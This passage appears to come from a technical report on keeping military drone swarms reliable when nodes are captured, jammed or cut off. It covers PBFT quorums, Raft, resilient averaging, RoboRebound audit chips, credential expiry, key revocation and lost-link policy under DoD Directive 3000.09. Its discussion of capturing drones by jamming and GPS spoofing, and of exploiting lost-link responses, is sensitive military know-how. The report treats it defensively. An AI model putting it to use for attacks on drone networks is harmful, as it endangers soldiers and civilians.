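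With f liars, the nodes need f + 1 rounds of messages. Otherwise the liars could withhold a second signed order and show it to a single honest node at the last moment. With signatures, the nodes need only f + 1 separate routes, because at least one contains no liar and a liar on any other route cannot alter the order without invalidating the signature.

A third node must be able to check the signature. The authentication codes that NC2S, the Portuguese command system, puts on its orders would not work. Both ends of a link hold the same key, so Station B could produce a code for an order that the command post never sent. NC2S credentials would work, because only the commander's terminal holds the private key that signs them.

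Signatures do not make a node's own reports true. Pirani and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of every distributed method. A captured drone can falsely report tanks on the bridge and then follow every rule of the procedure. The honest nodes will agree on what the drone reported, but they may wrongly conclude that the tanks are there.

The signed method also relies on timing. A node must know when it can stop waiting for further orders, but on a jammed radio network it cannot be sure that hearing nothing means no more were sent.

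### Quorums

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a method, usually called PBFT, that keeps honest nodes consistent without assuming that messages arrive on time. It again needs 3f + 1 nodes, even though nodes can authenticate one another's messages, because they cannot tell whether a silent node is a liar or an honest node with a bad link.

A node cannot wait for every node to answer, since the f liars may never do so. It can safely wait for 2f + 1 answers. The f nodes it has not heard from may all be honest but slow, in which case f of the answers come from liars. The other f + 1 answers are honest and form a majority of those received.

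PBFT therefore requires 2f + 1 nodes, called a quorum, to agree before the group acts. Any two quorums contain 4f + 2 votes, but there are only 3f + 1 nodes, so at least f + 1 nodes belong to both. At most f of those are liars, so at least one is honest. An honest node never votes for two different orders in the same place in the sequence, so two conflicting orders cannot both get a quorum.

If one of four nodes lies by voting both to attack and to hold, and each order needs three votes, the two orders cannot both pass. That would take six votes, but the three honest nodes cast one each and the liar casts two, for a total of five.

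PBFT reaches a decision in these steps:

1. A leader proposes an order and gives it a number in the sequence.
2. The other nodes tell everyone which order they received under that number. This exposes a leader that sent different orders to different nodes.
3. A node that sees a quorum for one order announces that it is ready to carry it out.
4. A node that receives a quorum of these announcements carries out the order.
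5. If the leader stalls, the others replace it.

An enemy who jams enough links can stop the group from deciding, but jamming cannot make two honest nodes carry out different orders under the same number.

Castro and Liskov built a file service on PBFT that ran only 3 percent slower on an ordinary computer network than a standard service with no copies. Reaching agreement takes longer over a tactical radio. With ten nodes, enough to tolerate three liars, a decision takes about 20 transmissions even if every node hears every broadcast. At 150 bytes each, these would occupy the HR-5000H, the radio used in the Portuguese trials, for about five seconds. If the nodes had to address each receiver separately, they would send 180 messages, taking about 43 seconds.

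The limit of f is also harder to keep as a mission goes on and the enemy takes over more nodes. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, added regular restarts that return each node to clean software, so that the limit applies to a short period instead of the system's whole life. A restart can remove an intruder's program, but it does little against an enemy who has physical possession of the machine. A quorum doesn't help if one shared flaw gives the enemy more than f nodes at once.

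### Is it enough to tolerate crashes?

Many computer systems use a kind of consensus that needs fewer nodes because it assumes nodes may crash but never lie. Raft, for example, needs only 2f + 1 nodes to survive f crashes, and its quorum is a simple majority of f + 1. Any two majorities share at least one node, which is enough if every node is honest but not if the shared node may be a liar. To survive three faults, Raft needs seven nodes and PBFT needs ten.

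*SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that Raft suits drone swarms better than Byzantine protocols do. In their view, drones mostly suffer crash faults, have little computing power or energy to spare, and need quick decisions, so Byzantine protocols add needless complexity. Their system uses Raft to correct false satellite positions. The drones elect a leader and send it their positions and the distances they measure to one another. If a drone's claimed position conflicts with most of the measured distances, the leader treats the drone as faulty and calculates a new position for it from its distances to the others.

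Dev and colleagues tested this in simulation, with up to eight spoofed drones in swarms of three to seventeen. They ran 10,000 trials for each swarm size, always with the smallest honest majority. The average error after correction was about 19 metres in the smallest swarms and 0.28 metres in the largest. The larger error in small swarms is to be expected, because in a swarm of three the leader has only two distances from which to locate the spoofed drone, and two distances do not fix a point. The claim that 2f + 1 drones suffice therefore needs some qualification, even when only the sensors are faulty.

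The simulation also assumed that every drone can reach every other on time and that only the sensors, not the computers or radios, might report false data. An enemy who took over the leader's computer could declare honest drones faulty and send them wrong positions, and Raft gives the other drones no way to overrule the leader.

In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) assume the opposite, that an adversary can capture several robots, reprogram them and use them against the rest. They examined 34 published protocols for teams of robots and found that false information from compromised members could mislead all of them. Their assumption fits contested airspace better, because a designer cannot assume every computer is honest when the enemy regularly recovers fallen drones.

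There is still a good argument for using Raft for some traffic. To exploit a drone that has come down behind enemy lines, often as a wreck, the enemy has to repair it or extract its keys, then bring a transmitter within range before the commander cancels its credentials. Crashes, dead batteries and spoofed receivers happen every day. Position updates are frequent, and the next one can correct a mistake in the last. An order to release a weapon is rare and cannot be taken back, so five extra seconds for a Byzantine quorum are easier to justify. A force could reasonably use Raft for position updates and PBFT for weapon release orders, provided that a false position from a captured leader could not by itself trigger a strike.

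### Blockchains in robot swarms

Some researchers store a swarm's decisions in a blockchain, a growing list of blocks of records in which each block contains a hash of the one before. Anyone who alters an old entry must also alter every later block, and the other robots can compare their own copies to spot the change. The robots can also run a smart contract, a program stored on the chain. Honest robots with the same chain get the same result from it, such as a list of suspects.

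A blockchain still needs a consensus procedure to choose the next block. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers compete to solve a deliberately laborious calculation. Dev and colleagues reject this for drones because it takes too much computing power and energy. It would also be a weak defence, since an enemy with a truck full of processors could outpace a swarm of small drones. A military swarm would do better to let only a fixed list of members add blocks. It then depends on the quorums described above, and using PBFT with a blockchain does not raise its limit of one liar in four nodes.

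The evidence from physical robots is encouraging but limited. Zakir and colleagues tested their expulsion votes on eight real robots, which kept the votes on a blockchain, so small machines can evidently maintain a shared chain and act on it. But their task, judging the colour of a floor, is much more forgiving than choosing a target. The liars also did the most harm by voting within the rules, which a tamper-proof record of the votes does not prevent.

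Gandhi and colleagues make a related objection to several earlier consensus schemes for robots, including a 2018 blockchain scheme. Those schemes handle robots that lie about what they observed, but not robots that break the protocol's rules.

### Agreeing on a number

Drones often need to agree on a quantity, such as a heading or the arrival time of a convoy. The simplest method is for each drone to average its value with its neighbours' values and repeat until all the values are nearly equal. A single liar can defeat this method by always reporting the same false value, because the honest drones gradually move all the way to it.

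W-MSR, the averaging method mentioned in the previous section, discards extreme values first. The designer chooses F, the number of lying neighbours that a drone should be able to withstand. In each round a drone does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest values above its own. If there are fewer than F above its own, it discards all of those.
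3. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
4. It averages what is left together with its own value.

Suppose a drone holds 100 and hears 99, 101, 102 and 500. A plain average is 180.4. With F = 1, the drone discards 500 and 99, and the average of 100, 101 and 102 is 101. The drone did not need to know that 500 was a lie, but it also lost 99, an honest value. A lie of 101.5 might be kept, but could do little damage. In a suitable network, the honest drones' values always stay between the lowest and highest of their starting values.

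A suitable network is (2F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two non-empty groups of nodes that do not overlap, at least one group contains a node with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. That node still has at least one outside value after discarding 2F, so a group cannot ignore the rest of the network forever. Pirani and colleagues report that this condition guarantees agreement even if every honest node has up to F liars among its neighbours. The total number of liars can therefore exceed F if they are spread out.

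High connectivity does not guarantee robustness. Suppose stations A and B have six drones each, and the drones in each group can all hear one another. Each of A's drones is also linked to exactly one of B's, 1 to 7, 2 to 8, and so on. This network is very well connected, since an enemy would have to remove six drones to cut it in two. Now suppose all twelve drones are honest, A's hold a heading of 90 degrees, B's hold a heading of 100, and F = 1. Each drone hears only one value that differs from its own and discards it as extreme, so the two groups never agree.

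Some papers do not clearly distinguish connectivity from robustness. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) refers to a "connectivity requirement" in its summary, although its proofs use robustness. A designer who took the summary literally could build the twelve-drone network above, which never settles.

Checking robustness is also hard. The problem is coNP-complete, so no known method can check every large network quickly, and a moving swarm's network keeps changing. Saulnier and colleagues avoid the check by using a pattern of links that is always robust enough. They divide the ground so that every point belongs to its nearest robot, and link robots whose areas touch. They proved that this network tolerates one liar, or two if each robot is also linked to its neighbours' neighbours.

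More links can do harm if the designer underestimates the number of liars. In one simulation, Saulnier and colleagues placed two liars among 100 robots but set F to 1. The honest robots still agreed on a safe value with the basic links, probably because no honest robot had both liars as neighbours. With the extra links, they converged on the value one liar was sending.

### The price in neighbours, radio traffic and movement

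Robots can also guarantee agreement by counting their neighbours. Lee and Panagou (2025) proved in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* that W-MSR works if every honest robot always has at least F + n/2 neighbours, where n is the number of robots and n/2 is rounded down. This version assumes that the whole network has at most F liars and that each liar sends the same value to all its neighbours. In a network of twelve drones, two of them liars, every honest drone needs at least eight of the other eleven as neighbours.

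A force that meets this condition cannot spread out very far. Lee and Panagou simulated eleven robots, two of them liars, and told them to scatter in four directions. Each honest robot needed seven neighbours within a radio range of 3 metres, so the robots soon stopped dispersing. The honest robots still reached agreement, but the liars could influence the formation by misreporting how well connected they were. Understating it kept the honest robots closer to them, and overstating it made the swarm spread out more.

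Each simulated robot broadcast its connection level 200 times a second and the value they were trying to agree on ten times a second. Eleven robots would send more than 2,000 messages a second, far more than the HR-5000H can handle. A real system could send fewer, but its drones would then need larger margins for movement between updates.

In the example force, drones that stay within range of eight others watch less ground, so the force has a worse view of the bridge. One jammer or burst of fire can also affect more of them.

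Flexible formations reduce the burden somewhat. In *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*, Lee and Panagou (2024) let robots swap neighbours as they moved, as long as the network stayed robust. Fifteen simulated robots got through each of two obstacle courses in just under 12 seconds. Robots that had to keep a fixed set of links failed to get out within 50 seconds in 36 of 50 attempts on one course and 18 of 50 on the other.

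The same method worked on eight small Crazyflie drones, one of them malicious. The honest drones kept the network robust and agreed on the value that their leaders were sending. But motion-capture cameras supplied the drones' positions, and one computer on the ground calculated all their movements. An enemy who took over that computer would have controlled the whole swarm. Both studies also left out liars that move in unexpected ways. In the 2025 work, Lee and Panagou assume that malicious robots follow the same movement rules as honest ones and never ram other robots.

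### A captured drone can ignore the vote

Consensus protects the honest nodes' decisions but gives them no control over a drone the enemy controls. The other eleven drones may agree unanimously to hold, put drone 7 on a blocklist and ignore everything it sends. Drone 7 can still fly, and if it carries a warhead, it can still dive at friendly troops.

In principle, PBFT could let several computers vote on how to control each drone. Gandhi and colleagues explain that this works poorly for mobile robots, because anyone who captures a drone carrying all the computers controls every vote, and spreading them across several drones means a brief loss of radio contact could cause a crash. They propose a weaker guarantee called bounded-time interaction, under which a compromised robot can misbehave only for a limited time before its own hardware shuts it down.

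Their system, RoboRebound, adds two small trusted chips to every robot. One sits between the sensors and the main computer. The other sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. Nobody can reprogram the chips after manufacture, and the main computer cannot reach the outside world except through them. The system works like this:

1. The chips pass on sensor readings, motor commands and radio messages, and add each one to a running hash.
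2. The main computer keeps the full log. Every few seconds it sends the latest part to several other robots and asks for an audit.
3. Each auditor uses the chips' hashes to check that nobody has altered the log. It then feeds the recorded inputs into its own copy of the control program and compares the results with what the robot actually did.
4. If everything matches, the auditor returns a token, a short authenticated approval that soon expires.
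5. If the motor chip does not hold current tokens from at least f + 1 other robots, it puts the robot into a safe mode, for example by cutting power to the motors.

If at most f robots are compromised, at least one of the f + 1 tokens must come from an honest auditor. A compromised robot can get that token only by behaving exactly as an honest one would. If a robot departs from its program, the chip disables it within one token lifetime of its first wrong action.

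Gandhi and colleagues simulated an attack on 25 robots moving as a group towards a destination. After 15 seconds, one compromised robot began to send false positions in the names of the others. The honest robots stayed back as if something were blocking their way. With RoboRebound switched on, the attacker briefly disturbed the formation before its chip disabled it, and the rest ended up roughly where they would have been without an attack. No honest robot went into safe mode in any of the simulations.

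The team built the chips into a wheeled robot, using processors that cost about €3 each and programs of 106 and 145 lines. In the worst case, the busier chip used about 17 percent of its capacity and the other about 6 percent. These physical tests show that the chips can keep up, but the team did not stage the attack on real robots, so the evidence that the whole system stops an attacker comes from simulation.

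Radio traffic is a larger burden. Each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes a second. To guard against three compromised robots, each robot must send its log to four auditors, which takes about 26 kilobits a second per robot. That was well within the capacity of the simulated Wi-Fi, but it is more than five times what the HR-5000H can carry for a single drone.

Several of RoboRebound's assumptions are hard to meet in a war. The audit works only if the control program always gives the same output for the same input, and the small chips would have difficulty processing data from a laser scanner. The chips also record a spoofed GPS position just as they would a true one, so a drone misled by spoofing still passes its audit. More seriously, all the chips in a swarm share one master key. Gandhi and colleagues exclude attackers with the time and equipment to open a chip, but Rebolo and colleagues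 assume that a captor can extract everything on a drone. If a captor can extract the key from one chip, the whole swarm's tokens can no longer be trusted.

The time limit also protects against some kinds of harm better than others. The simulated robots audited one another every four seconds, and a token has to last longer than that. At 20 metres per second, a captured drone that turned on the others just after renewing its tokens could travel 80 metres or more before it lost power. Gandhi and colleagues accept that a robot could do lasting damage in that time and suggest keeping robots further apart. Extra distance may prevent a collision, but it cannot undo the release of a munition. A weapon therefore needs a check before release, such as a quorum of human approvals.

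A flying drone also needs a safe mode that does more than cut the motors, and it may enter that mode even when nothing is wrong. The motor chip cannot distinguish a robot that has failed its audits from one whose requests never got through, so an enemy could disable honest drones by jamming them for long enough. Longer-lasting tokens would help drones get through jamming but would give a captured drone the same extra time to do damage.

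## What happens when nodes are cut off or lose contact?

RoboRebound stops both captured robots and honest robots that are jammed. Commanders face the same difficulty throughout a mission, because they must shut out some nodes on purpose while others drop out by accident. A strict rule for nodes they want to shut out also applies strictly to those that lose contact by accident.

### Cancelling a node's permissions

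In NC2S, the Portuguese command system, a commander can shut out a captured station by having the certificate authority revoke its certificate, which removes it from the whole network, or by revoking a single credential, which closes one link. Either way, the commander's terminal broadcasts a new signed revocation list. Each node that receives the list checks the signature and dates, replaces its older copy, passes the list on, and drops any session that the list cancels.

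Cancelling a credential is quick when the nodes are in contact. Judging from the handover times that Rebolo and colleagues published, a cancelled credential took effect in about 0.03 seconds over Wi-Fi and about 0.6 seconds when the command link ran over the tactical radio. But drones 7 to 12 normally hear from the command post through station B, and whoever holds B can withhold the list of cancelled credentials. The list then has to reach those drones by another route, for instance from one of station A's drones that comes within radio range.

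The lists also expire, and a node without a current list rejects every new credential. A captor who blocks new lists can therefore open new links only until the existing list expires. But an uncompromised drone that has been out of contact for that long cannot accept a new station either.

### How long should a credential last?

Expiry is the only form of revocation that works without contact. For example, if credentials last six hours and the commander renews them only as they run out, an enemy that captures station B just after a renewal and blocks all notices can use B's drones for six hours. If the capture comes at a random moment, the enemy has three hours on average. An honest station that loses contact can likewise work for at most six hours, and three on average, before it locks itself out.

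Renewing credentials early does not solve this problem. If stations renew six-hour credentials every hour, any station that loses contact has between five and six hours left on its credential. An honest crew can depend on having that time, but so can anyone who captures the station.

Renewing credentials more often, so that each can expire sooner, takes little radio time. Renewing all fourteen in the example force takes about 6.5 seconds over the tactical radio, because both ends of each link need a copy. Doing that every fifteen minutes would use less than 1 percent of the radio's capacity. However, an enemy who jammed the command post for fifteen minutes would then leave both stations unable to command their drones.

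A designer can reduce the harm a captor could do by making dangerous permissions expire sooner than harmless ones. For example, permission to arm a warhead might last ten minutes, permission to steer an hour, and permission to order a drone home twelve hours. A cut-off crew could then recover its drones long after it had lost permission to arm their warheads. A captor could still steer a drone into something for up to an hour. NC2S puts one expiry time on each credential, so it would need a separate credential for each permission.

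Credential expiry depends on the drone's clock. An enemy can set the clock back to keep an expired credential valid, or forward to lock out the rightful crew. The drone should therefore check expiry against an internal clock that a GPS signal cannot reset by more than a few seconds.

### Changing a shared key

A node can close a session with one bad neighbour without affecting other nodes, but cutting a node off from a shared key is harder. Suppose the force broadcasts its position reports under one group key, so that a single transmission reaches every node that needs it. Sixteen of the seventeen nodes hold the key; the relay does not, because it only forwards traffic. If the enemy captures drone 7, the other fifteen holders need a new key that drone 7 cannot read. The obvious method is to send the key to each of them separately, which takes fifteen messages.

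A key tree does it in seven. Before the mission, staff divide the sixteen nodes into pairs, fours and eights, and every one of these groups has its own key. A node holds its own key plus those of its pair, its four, its eight and the whole force. To remove drone 7, the commander replaces the four group keys that it holds:

1. Drone 8, its partner, receives a new pair key, encrypted under drone 8's own key. This takes one message.
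2. The new key for the four goes out twice, once under the new pair key and once under the key of the other pair.
3. The new key for the eight goes out twice in the same way, and so does the new key for the whole force.

The saving grows with the size of the force. Removing one node from 1,024 takes 19 messages instead of 1,023. However, an honest drone that misses the key change because it is out of contact must prove its identity individually before it can rejoin. The change protects only later messages, because the old key still opens whatever the enemy recorded earlier.

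### Erasing keys

A drone about to fall into enemy hands can erase its own keys, but choosing the trigger is difficult. A crash sensor may not survive the crash, and a timer may erase the keys of a drone that has only lost contact behind a hill. Landing outside a marked friendly area is a better trigger, as long as the drone can determine its position.

People are also unreliable at destroying secrets. When an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in April 2001, after colliding with a Chinese fighter, its crew tried to destroy the secret material on board but did not finish. The crew of a ground station under attack would have less time. A commander who suspects that a node has been captured should assume that the erasure failed and revoke everything the node held, even if the node sent a message confirming that its keys were gone, because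 its captor could have sent that message.

### Quarantine and readmission

Evicting a suspect drone is a harsh response when it may only have a dirty lens. Quarantine is a milder response in which the other nodes stop acting on the suspect's reports and remove its control over others, but keep a link open so that somebody can find out what is wrong. In NC2S, the commander could quarantine a suspect station by reducing its credentials from control to monitoring.

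*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes software that takes such steps automatically. It measures a system's behaviour, summarises the measurements as a "health state", and isolates or restarts parts that cross a limit set by the owner. To save time, it reacts to anything abnormal without first establishing whether an attacker caused it. It also checks periodically whether the system has recently been in a known secure state, and restarts the software if not. The team, from the Dutch research institute TNO, has built this for programs that run in cloud-style containers and offers its guidelines for early prototypes.

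Applying this idea to drones raises some problems. For services that must not stop, Finner and colleagues suggest starting a healthy copy before shutting down the compromised one, but a small drone may have only one autopilot computer, and restarting it in flight could cause a crash. A clean restart also restores any flaw in the approved software, so the attacker can get back in the same way. False alarms, as calculated earlier, could also quarantine nearly half of a large force's honest nodes within an hour. An automatic system therefore needs a limit on how many nodes it may quarantine at once, with a person deciding whether to quarantine any more.

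Readmitting a drone should take longer than quarantining it. A reasonable sequence would be a clean restart, attestation, new keys, and a period in which the other nodes check the drone's reports against their own without relying on them. NC2S's ordinary key renewal is not enough, because it reuses a secret that an intruder may already have. A drone that spent time in enemy hands should not rejoin over the radio, since attestation checks only its software and cannot rule out an added transmitter or an altered sensor.

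### Stopping a weapon from a distance

The network's blocklists can't protect some of a captured drone's potential victims, so commanders would like to be able to switch off the drone itself. Remote shutdown can work well against a thief who needs the machine to stay connected. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the new users reportedly found that somebody had locked it remotely. Remote shutdown is less effective against a soldier who knows about it and removes the antenna.

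An enemy who steals the stop command can use it to disable the nodes it was meant to control. On 24 February 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, attackers got into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian armed forces used. They sent legitimate management commands to tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The commands overwrote part of the modems' memory and disabled them. As a side effect, thousands of wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

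A military designer can limit this risk by giving every drone its own stop key, so that no single message can stop all twelve, and by requiring two people at separate terminals to sign each stop command. The command should also do no more than necessary. If it turns out to be false, operators can recover from having made the warhead safe and sent the drone to a landing point, but not from having wiped the autopilot.

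The alternative is to stop a drone that has not received permission to continue, as RoboRebound does. Removing the antenna does not defeat this, though jamming can trigger it. Stopping when permission doesn't arrive is usually the better way for a weapon to fail, but probably not for a surveillance drone over friendly ground.

### What should a drone do when the radio goes quiet?

Most gaps in contact are short, so a drone should normally wait a little, and perhaps climb to get a clearer line of sight to its station. If contact does not return, the drone has five main options, and the best one depends on what it carries. The table compares them for a surveillance drone, a loitering munition (a drone with a warhead that circles until it attacks) and a drone boat.

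| Response | Surveillance drone | Loitering munition | Drone boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the aircraft and its recordings, but may lead the enemy to its crew | Brings a live warhead back to its crew | Possible with enough fuel, but may take hours |
| Loiter | Suits short gaps, but drains the battery | Suits short gaps, but exposes it to air defences | Cheap, since it can drift, but easy to find |
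| Land or stop | May hand the drone to the enemy | Leaves an unexploded warhead on the ground | May drift ashore or into a civilian ship |
| Continue the task | Low risk if it only records | Acceptable only against a target a person has already chosen | The same, with civilian shipping nearby |
| Self-destruct | Wasteful unless it carries valuable secrets | Often sensible over empty ground | Keeps the boat from the enemy, if no ship is close |

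A drone that returns home after losing contact can wait only as long as its battery allows. Suppose drone 7 is 12 kilometres from home with 25 minutes of battery left, 5 of which it must keep in reserve. At 20 metres per second the trip takes 10 minutes, so the drone can wait 10 minutes before turning back. A headwind of 8 metres per second lengthens the trip to nearly 17 minutes and leaves little more than 3 for waiting. A fixed timer would be wrong in one case or the other, so the autopilot has to recalculate the wait during flight. The simple backup controller used in runtime assurance is a good place for this logic, which must work when other software has failed.

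Fallback programs sometimes fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault stopped it from making its programmed return. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. A year earlier, the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan after the crew lost control and the drone headed for the border.

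A weak self-destruction plan can let an enemy inspect a lost node. In September 2022 an explosive drone boat, almost certainly Ukrainian, washed up near the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Russian forces were able to photograph and inspect it before blowing it up at sea. The first large drone-boat attack on the harbour came weeks later.

### Primary, alternate, contingency, emergency

Armies try to avoid losing contact altogether by agreeing on four ways to communicate, in order of preference. This is a PACE plan, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The example force might use:

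- the hilltop relay as its primary path
- a satellite terminal at each station as the alternate
- a drone flown high as a temporary relay for contingencies
- orders agreed in advance for an emergency, such as "withdraw at 15:00 unless you hear otherwise"

Both ends need the same rule for when to switch to the next path, or one will be calling over the satellite while the other is still listening on the relay. An NC2S node that cannot reach another retries up to three times at 20-second intervals, so a minute without an answer would be a reasonable trigger for switching.

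The paths must also fail separately. If four paths each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently, all four are down at once 0.01 percent of the time. If all four terminals share a generator that is out of action 2 percent of the time, the force is cut off at least 200 times as often. Ukraine's forces depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. When a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the whole front. A unit with Starlink as both its primary and alternate path would have lost both at once.

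An enemy can also exploit the order of the list. If the primary path carries signed messages but the emergency signal is a coloured flare, an enemy can jam the first three paths and leave the force obeying a signal that anyone can send. Unsigned signals should therefore only mean something cautious, such as stop or withdraw.

### Messages that wait

Ordinary networks need a complete path from sender to receiver at one moment. In a store-and-forward network, each node keeps a message until the next link opens, which greatly reduces delays when links are poor. If a message must cross three links, each open at random for one minute in ten, all three are open together about one minute in a thousand, so the average wait on an ordinary network is nearly 17 hours. If nodes store the message, it waits about 10 minutes at each link, or half an hour in all. DARPA funded work on such networks for the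 military in the 2000s, and NASA uses related methods to communicate with spacecraft.

Store-and-forward does not work with NC2S as it stands, because a receiver rejects any message more than about 400 milliseconds old. An order that may take half an hour to arrive needs a serial number to prevent replay and an expiry time set by its author. It also needs the author's signature, so that a captured drone carrying the message cannot alter it between links.

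Even a genuine order can be dangerous if it is carried out late. An order to strike the vehicles on a bridge may be right at 14:00 but terrible at 14:30 if friendly troops have reached the bridge by then. Late reports do less harm, as long as the receiver can see when they were made.

### Handing over tasks and leadership

When drone 7 drops out of contact, another drone should take over watching the bridge. One common method is an auction, in which each drone calculates how much flying the task would require and the lowest bid wins. But if drone 7 has lost only its radio, it carries on with the task, and two drones end up doing it. This is merely wasteful when the task is watching a bridge, but if two drones carry out the same strike, the second may hit the site after rescuers arrive.

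A lease can prevent two drones from carrying out the same strike. Drone 7 receives the strike task for, say, 60 seconds at a time and must drop it if it cannot renew the lease. The other drones wait 60 seconds, plus a margin for differences between their clocks, before giving the task to someone else. This delays the strike by about a minute, but no drone duplicates it unless drone 7 fails to follow the lease rules.

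Nodes can replace a leader in a similar way, by voting. If jamming splits the twelve drones into groups of seven and five, only the group of seven has a majority, so there can't be two leaders. The group of five has no leader, and if the drones split evenly, neither half has one. Drones without a leader can keep watching and avoiding collisions under rules stored before take-off, and postpone anything that needs the whole force to agree.

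### The American rule on lost communications

The US rule for armed drones that lose contact changed in January 2023. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, had set a requirement for semi-autonomous weapons carried on unmanned platforms. These weapons attack only targets an operator has selected. The directive required them to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets" or groups that an authorised person had not already chosen.

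The current edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), omits that sentence. It keeps a general rule that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the link is down, it cannot get that input, so it must break off. But losing the link does not by itself require a weapon to break off. If the commander has ordered a drone to attack a particular column before 15:00 and the link fails at 14:50, the drone may still attack that column until 15:00.

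The Pentagon has replaced the old flat ban with a special review by senior officials, which indirectly preserves part of it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone built to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has such a mode. It therefore needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless another exemption applies, such as the one for supervised defence against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, treats the 2023 edition of the directive as the latest and notes that Congress must now be told of any waiver.

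Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to a different deletion. The 2012 edition called for weapons robust enough to avoid failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the new edition drops those words. An unnamed official said the word "control" had caused confusion. This deletion probably matters less than the missing rule on lost links, since the new edition still requires designers to guard against interference by unauthorised people.

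The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so eight of the twelve in the example force fall outside it. It also does not specify what an armed drone should do after breaking off.

### Jamming a drone to make it go home

An enemy who knows how nodes respond to lost contact can trigger that response by jamming them. Suppose all twelve drones watching a bridge turn for home after two minutes without contact. The enemy jams them for two minutes and sends its vehicles towards the bridge. If the drones fly for three minutes before they regain contact, they need another three to get back, so the bridge goes unwatched for six minutes. If the drones were set to self-destruct instead, the same two minutes of jamming would destroy all twelve.

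Returning drones can also show an enemy where to aim its artillery. To capture a drone intact, an enemy can jam its link, wait for it to turn for home and then feed its GPS receiver false positions. An Iranian engineer said that Iran captured the American RQ-170 this way. Whether or not that happened, an enemy has reason to try this on a drone that relies on GPS alone to return.

Designers can make a drone's response to losing contact less useful to the enemy. Drones can return to a point some distance from the crew and navigate the last part by camera. They can also wait for random lengths of time, or respond differently from one another, with half staying over the bridge and half leaving, for example. Their behaviour should not be too unpredictable, because friendly air defences need to know where a silent drone is going to avoid shooting it down.

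### Evidence from Ukraine and from DARPA

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence about drones under heavy jamming, though few of the figures separate jamming from other causes of loss. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in 2022 that a Ukrainian quadcopter survived about three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone about six. They judged that only about a third of drone missions succeeded. In early 2025 the institute reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, and that jamming was one of several causes.

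Both armies have responded mainly by relying less on radio. Some drones now trail a thin optical fibre, which nobody can jam but which limits their range and can snag or break. Others lock a camera onto a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch on their own. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and pilots probably save the better drones for better opportunities. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain by selection alone, and it is consistent with the fact that jamming the control link has no effect once the drone stops using it. But without that link, the pilot can no longer call off the strike.

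DARPA worked on the same problem for groups of larger drones in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. In flight tests at Yuma, Arizona, in 2018 and 2019, Tigershark drones flew together with simulated ones, at first under a human supervisor. When the testers cut communications, the drones kept to their plan, shared out tasks among themselves and reacted to threats that appeared on the way. DARPA judged the tests a success, but its public accounts were mostly descriptive. They show that a cut-off group can keep working, but not how much worse it performs than a connected one. The tests also did not cover drones that had been turned against the group.

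### Measuring graceful degradation

Graceful degradation means losing capability in planned steps as parts fail, instead of all at once. To test a force for this, testers can remove nodes and plot mission performance against the share of nodes lost. They need at least two curves, one for random losses such as breakdowns and one for targeted attacks. They produce the first by removing randomly chosen nodes over many trials, and the second by removing the nodes whose loss does the most damage, because a competent enemy will target those.

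A simple measure for the example force is the share of its twelve drones whose reports still reach the command post. The table gives exact calculations of this share for three designs, assuming the terminal is safe. The first is the force as it stands. The second adds a relay on another hill. In the third, every drone can also report through either station. The random figures are averages.

| Nodes lost | One relay: random | One relay: targeted | Two relays: random | Two relays: targeted | Two relays, either station: random | Two relays, either station: targeted |
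|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 88% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| 2 | 63% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| 3 | 48% | 0% | 63% | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| 4 | 36% | 0% | 51% | 0% | 66% | 0% |

The existing force loses all its reports if an enemy hits the relay. A test that removes one node at random picks the relay only one time in fifteen, so the force keeps 80 percent of its reports on average and looks fairly robust. Testers should therefore report the worst runs as well as the average. The third design copes well with any single loss, but two well-chosen hits can still stop all its reports, so anyone who expects a second hit needs a third relay and a third station.

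Counting reports only indirectly measures whether the force achieves its mission, which is to stop vehicles from crossing the bridge. Cut-off drones may still stop some vehicles under stored orders, and a force with perfect communications may fail to stop them. A full trial would count the vehicles that crossed and any attacks on the wrong targets, and measure how long the force took to recover.

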